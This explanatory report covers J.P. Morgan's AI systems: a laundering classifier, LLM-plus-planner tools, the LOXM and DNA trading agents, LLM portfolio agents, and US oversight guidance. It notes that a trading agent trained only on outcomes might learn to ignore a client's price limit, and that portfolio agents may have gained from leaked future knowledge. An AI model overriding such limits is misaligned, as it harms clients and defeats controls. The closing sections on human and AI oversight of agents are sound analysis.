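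Each simulated customer has goals, such as working for a company or buying a house, and a planner works out the actions that achieve them. Criminal customers have both ordinary and criminal goals. New goals appear at random as the simulation runs, and the customer plans again. The result is a *trace*, a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. The simulated bank sees only part of the trace. For example, it can see who owns an account, but not what the customer is trying to achieve or whether the money came from a crime.

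The classifier, CABBOT, had ten known traces of each kind to learn from. It gives a new trace the label of the known trace most similar to it. The simplest of its four measures of distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{number of action names in both traces}}{\text{number of action names in either trace}}.$$

One customer might open an account, receive a salary and pay a bill, while another opens an account, pays a bill and makes a transfer. They share two of four action names, so the distance is 0.5. The most elaborate measure also compares the people and accounts involved and how each action changed the state. Banks have to give reasons when they report a suspicious customer to the authorities, and an investigator can look at the known trace that CABBOT matched.

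In the first tests, on 20 new traces, accuracy was 100% under most conditions. This was partly accidental, because the simulated criminals created companies and the ordinary customers could not. When the researchers hid the information about companies, accuracy with the simplest measure fell to 85%. When they also hid other revealing details, it fell to 65%, though accuracy with the elaborate measure stayed at 100%.

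They then let ordinary customers create companies too, and compared CABBOT with a decision tree, a standard classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The table shows the range of accuracy for traces of 10 to 350 steps.

| What the bank sees | CABBOT | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a bank normally could | 100% | 75–95% |
| Transactions only | 80–100% | 60–90% |
| Connections only | 80–85% | 55–85% |

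CABBOT also recognised a form of laundering that was absent from its known traces. It again classified all 20 test traces correctly, but needed 8.3 observations on average to settle on an answer, up from 2.75.

All these data were simulated, and the same program produced the known traces and the test traces. Borrajo and colleagues left the connection to real data for future work. The tests were also small enough that a classifier with a 10% error rate would get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than they were in the experiment because real launderers are rare. If one customer in 1,000 launders money and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 98% of alerts will concern innocent people.

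### Adding a language model

Planners need their tasks in a formal language, usually PDDL, which Veloso helped to define in 1998. Few office workers can write it, so the laboratory has a language model translate the request and a planner make the plan. *TRIP-PAL* (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) does this for travel, and *GenPlanX: Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) does it for office tasks such as querying databases, sending emails and making slides.

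In GenPlanX, the language model turns a request into a list of objects, starting facts and goals. People wrote the possible actions in advance, each with a matching piece of Python code. The planner finds a sequence of actions. The system then runs the code for each action, checks that it worked and plans again if it did not.

One test asked for a chart based on either of two databases. The first has a cost of 1 to read and 5 to query, and the second has a cost of 2 for each step. The planner chose the second, which has the lower total cost despite its higher reading cost. When asked to plan the task directly, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a correct plan in four of five attempts but never the lowest-cost one. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a correct plan three times and the lowest-cost plan twice. Both models succeeded every time after hints, some of which pointed out the specific mistake.

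The example covers a single task and contains a small error. The user's request gives the cost of reading the second database as 3, but the task passed to the planner gives it as 2. The second database has the lower cost either way, but the planner guarantees the best plan only for the task it receives, and a translation error could make that task different from the one the user wanted.

Language models have also improved a great deal since. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models and planners on 360 new and much harder problems. In the 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when all the meaningful names were replaced by random strings.

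The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore no longer a good argument for GenPlanX. Their invalid plans are not a decisive objection either, because a simple program can check plans and reject the invalid ones, as Corrêa and colleagues did. The planner's remaining advantages are that it can guarantee a lowest-cost plan, which their test did not require, and that it needs far less computing power. Borrajo and colleagues show GenPlanX reading an Outlook calendar and producing PowerPoint slides, but they report no trial with employees and no deployment.

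### Planning for what must never happen

A planner can also test a procedure by searching for a way to reach an outcome that should be impossible. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approval process in which no application should be both approved and escalated for review. The planner reveals a flaw in the process by finding a plan that does both: submit the application, escalate it because of concerns about the client, then approve it directly. This is probably the closest the planning research comes to J.P. Morgan's long-term goal of checking all its processes for compliance.

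The new part is the automatic repair, in which the program adds requirements to actions or changes their effects until no plan can reach the forbidden state, trying to make as few changes as possible. The researchers compared several methods on 90 artificial and standard test problems. The fastest picks one fact in the forbidden state and stops every action from producing it. It succeeded on all 90, but on the artificial problems it made 47.8% more changes than necessary. The next best method succeeded on 49. It collects up to 100 plans that reach the forbidden state and looks for the fewest changes that block them all.

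A successful repair can still ruin the procedure. In the approval example, the fastest method would block either all approvals or all escalations. Either repair rules out the forbidden state with a single change, so both are optimal by the paper's definition, which does not require that legitimate applications can still get through. The researchers can restrict which changes the program may make, but someone who understands the process has to choose those restrictions.

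## How much does the bank let its trading systems decide on their own?

The laboratory's dealer agents traded only in simulation, and its planning systems did not trade. LOXM, the bank's machine-learning program for executing clients' share orders, came from the equities trading business, not the laboratory. The bank reportedly began deploying it in Europe in early 2017 and worldwide at the end of that year (FIA, *Exploring data with AI*, 2018).

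### What LOXM decides

LOXM places *limit orders*, which are offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. It chooses the quantity and price of each order and how long to leave it in the market, but not which shares a client should buy. Vacslav Glukhov, who headed the bank's quantitative research on electronic trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described it this way at a conference in May 2018, covered in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018). If LOXM leaves an order in place too long, the price may move away and the client pays more.

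The bank trained LOXM by reinforcement learning. The agent placed simulated orders, and a simulator calculated which would trade and how they would move the price. In Glukhov's description, the simulator scored the agent using a reward formula written by people. This does not match FIA's explanation of reinforcement learning as learning from human feedback.

According to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), David Fellah, who led one of the bank's quantitative research groups, told the Financial Times that the bank restricted what LOXM could do while it learned. He said the bank also kept LOXM within the risk framework for all its electronic trading, which internal control groups oversee and regulators validate. Without a list of the restrictions, it is hard to tell how much freedom LOXM had.

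The bank claimed significant savings from the European trial, according to Pulse's *JPMorgan takes AI use to the next level*, but it did not publish full results. A convincing test would assign similar orders at random to LOXM and to an older program, then compare the prices paid with the market price when each order arrived. Without random assignment, either program could look better just because it received easier orders or traded in a calmer month.

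In 2017 the bank's executives expected this kind of learning to eventually take over market making and hedging. A year later, Glukhov was more cautious, saying it was not self-evident that deep learning had a clear future in electronic trading and that the bank was moving step by step.

### One order, several layers

The best technical account is *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (2018), by Bacoyannis, Glukhov and three colleagues on the electronic trading team. It describes the second generation of a learned program for placing limit orders. The paper never mentions LOXM, but the program does the same job, so it is probably LOXM or a closely related program.

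The bank's researchers wanted to replace trading programs that ran to tens of thousands of lines of handwritten code, with new special cases added all the time. This is difficult because trading involves so many decisions. A program that reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, while a game of chess lasts about 40 moves and a game of Go about 200. Each decision can also involve several orders at once. A purchase that looks bad now may look excellent by the end of the day, so it is hard to tell which decisions deserve credit for the result.

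The team therefore split the problem into layers. Suppose a client wants to buy 36,000 shares today for at most $20.10 each. The highest bid is $19.99, and the lowest asking price is $20.01.

| Layer | What it settles | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Client's instructions | What to trade, limits and attitude to risk | Buy 36,000 shares at $20.10 or less |
| Schedule | How fast to trade | One hour, or about 600 shares a minute |
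| Longer-term policy | How to combine different kinds of order | Mostly patient orders this minute |
| Local policies | Price, size and timing of each order | Bid $19.99 for 400 shares and buy 200 at $20.01 |

The schedule balances the effect of fast buying on the price against the risk of waiting, according to how the client weighs the two. The lower layers decide how to keep to the schedule. The patient order for 400 shares saves two cents a share if someone sells to the agent at $19.99. But if the price rises whenever nobody does, and the agent then has to pay $20.03, waiting saves money on average only if the order has a better than even chance of being filled. The agent also tries to match the size and price of its orders to everyone else's, so that other traders do not detect its plan.

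Bacoyannis and colleagues trained each local policy separately on its own short-term reward, then trained longer-term policies to combine them. They also used traders' experience to write rules for the upper layer. For part of the training they used parameter search, which tries many settings of the program, scores each on whole simulated orders and keeps the best. This meant they didn't have to design a reward for every step.

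Some limits have to come from outside the learning process. An agent can learn from experience that an action tends to lose money, but not that a client or a regulator has forbidden it. Paying $20.11 in the example would break the client's instructions, yet it would look like a good decision if the price then rose to $20.30. An agent trained only on trading results might therefore learn to ignore the limit. A fixed rule that blocks any order above $20.10 enforces the limit whatever the agent has learned.

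The layers also make the program's decisions easier to explain, as regulators in some regions require. If an order costs more than expected, the team can check whether the schedule was too fast or the patient orders went unfilled. This shows which layer made the decision, but if a neural network made it, the reason may still be unclear.

### Clients who want different things

A client's objectives can conflict. For example, a pension fund might sell American shares and buy European ones, and want the two totals to stay roughly equal so that it is not exposed to the exchange rate. If sales reach $5 million while purchases are at $3 million, the agent can buy faster at worse prices, or delay the remaining sales and risk the American shares falling in price. Bacoyannis and colleagues had no rigorous way to combine such objectives and listed this as an open question.

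They did have a proposal for uncertainty. The laboratory's market makers had a risk penalty in their reward, whereas the trading team ranked actions by their *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed result that the client would value as much as the uncertain one:

$$\mathrm{CE}(X) = U^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[U(X)]\big).$$

Here $X$ is the uncertain result and $U$ is a utility function, which describes how much the client values each possible result.

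Suppose buying quickly is almost certain to save the client 4.5 cents a share compared with the maximum price, while buying slowly saves either one cent or nine, with equal probability. Slow buying saves five cents on average, so a client who is indifferent to risk should prefer it. A cautious client might have the utility function $U(x) = \sqrt{x}$. The average of $\sqrt{1}$ and $\sqrt{9}$ is 2, and squaring it gives a certainty equivalent of four cents. That is less than 4.5 cents, so this client should prefer to buy quickly.

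The same method makes distant rewards count for less, because the range of possible results widens with time. Reinforcement learning usually needs a separate discount factor for that. But somebody still has to choose the utility function $U$. A client who asks for "medium urgency" has not specified one, and the agent cannot detect that the bank has chosen the wrong one.

Bacoyannis and colleagues report that parameter search improved execution, but they give no figures. They acknowledge that their simulator could not fully reproduce a real market, particularly how the market responds to the agent's own orders. One solution they suggest is an artificial market with many different agents, and the laboratory later built something similar.

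### The currency system that the bank withdrew

In 2019 the bank launched Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution (DNA), a learned system for currency orders that combined the bank's existing execution algorithms into a single strategy. According to a Reuters story in Business Recorder, the system itself determined how to execute each client's order. In The Trade's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms*, the bank explained that DNA used simulated market conditions to choose an execution style and order placement, then used reinforcement learning to assess the individual placements.

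DNA therefore had more options to choose from than LOXM did in Glukhov's description. The bank later phased out DNA, citing its complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients, according to FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*.

This does not mean that DNA traded badly. A simpler model may be the better product even if its average price is slightly worse, because the client can check what it did. If a client asks why an order was expensive and the algorithm spread it evenly over an hour, the bank can show that the price rose in the second half. If a neural network changed its approach three times during that hour, the bank has to explain each change.

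Glukhov had anticipated the problem in 2018, when he said the bank could not simply tell clients and regulators that it had trained the agent and "that's what the machine tells us". In an interview quoted by FIA that year, Veloso said her team was working on AI systems that could explain themselves at different levels of detail. One result is the laboratory's method for explaining office schedules, but those schedules follow known rules, which makes them much easier to explain than a neural network.

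### Agents that choose a portfolio

In July 2026 the bank reported a test in which AI agents made a much larger decision, how to divide money between shares and bonds. The work came from a team of market strategists under Thomas Salopek, not from the laboratory. The agents used language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eMarketer's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. The agents classified the state of the market, for example as "stagflation" (weak growth with high inflation) or "risk-off" (investors selling risky assets), then chose a suitable allocation.

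PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reported that all eight agents beat both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. Over the past two decades, the best agent would have earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio, with smaller swings, according to 李's *AI基金经理更厉害*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If the 60/40 portfolio had returned 7% a year, the agent would have finished the two decades with about 14% more money than that portfolio.

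The main problem is that the agents' language models learned from text written after most of the test period, so their decisions may have reflected information about what happened next. When a model is asked how many shares to hold in September 2008, its answer may draw on accounts of the crash, even if the researchers show it only earlier data. Removing the dates might not help, because inflation and interest rate figures could be enough to identify the month. Shaw (2026) reports in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had "essentially cheated".

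*Profit Mirage*, a paper Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, examined trading strategies based on language models. The strategies' returns collapsed on data from after the models' training, and even the best agents lost at least half of their performance. The paper did not examine the bank's agents, but they are exposed to the same problem.

The result could also be luck. If the gap between the agent's return and the portfolio's varied from year to year with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the average gap over 20 years would have a standard error of about 0.67 points, almost as large as the reported 0.7. That all eight agents won is weaker evidence than it seems, because they faced the same history and probably shared much of the same knowledge.

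The strategists warned against overconfidence based on historical tests. They wrote that they were enthusiastic about such agents but "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". Their caution seems right on this evidence. A test on new data would avoid the memory problem, but with a gap this small it could take decades to produce a clear result.

### What US guidance covers

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2, on the risks of relying on models. The text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends that banks generally validate a model before its first use, monitor it afterwards and have independent experts challenge it. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable,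 but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Other AI models are covered. Salopek's agents depend on generative models, so they would fall outside the guidance if the bank used them to manage money. It is less clear whether the guidance covers LOXM and DNA. Neither is a language model, but researchers call any program that learns to act an "agent", and the guidance does not define "agentic". The regulators probably had newer systems in mind, in which case programs like LOXM are covered.

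So the guidance most clearly applies to conventional models, and it leaves each bank to set its own controls for the systems with the most freedom to act. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which, like the guidance, is not binding. The OCC (2026), which calls AI "Super Intelligence" following an executive order, bases its approach on the consequences of failure and how much authority a system has. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents.

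Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person either approves an action before it happens (a human *in* the loop) or monitors the system and can intervene (a human *on* the loop). Nobody could approve 3,600 trading decisions an hour, so an execution agent can have only a human on the loop, backed by fixed limits. A portfolio agent that proposes a new allocation once a month could easily have a human in the loop.

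### Longer tasks and AI overseers

The bank's own statements about safe autonomy are much more general. On the laboratory's agenda page, JPMorgan lists explainability and trusted AI under Safe Human-AI Interaction, and says it aims to "agentize" policy compliance by automating compliance checks. These are research aims and do not show which controls apply to any particular trading system.

In June 2026 the bank planned to introduce agents later that year that could work for hours without human intervention, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026). Waldron, the chief analytics officer, expected them to handle office workflows of one or two hours across several programs once they had passed security and governance checks, crypto.news reported. The bank also attributed a 20% rise in gross sales at its private bank to AI tools that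 review clients and markets overnight. That is a commercial reason to use agents more widely, but it is little evidence that they can work safely unsupervised, and none of these plans involves letting them trade.

Veloso thinks that people will not be able to keep track of so many agents. In her April 2026 interview with Evident, she asked who would know whether agents do what they declare they do, and how a bank would shut down those that are unused or systematically wrong. She is waiting for a breakthrough in "the AI control of AI agents", in which agents keep learning from people and from their own experience to control other agents. Her robots asked people for help when they reached their limits, but that becomes impractical if thousands of agents ask at once.

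A simple calculation supports Veloso. Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are wrong, and an overseeing agent catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. People would then review about 109 actions instead of 10,000, but one wrong action would still get through. If the overseer runs on the same language model as the agents it checks, it may well miss the mistakes they are most likely to make. And if it keeps learning, as she proposes, the bank will have to keep testing the overseer too.
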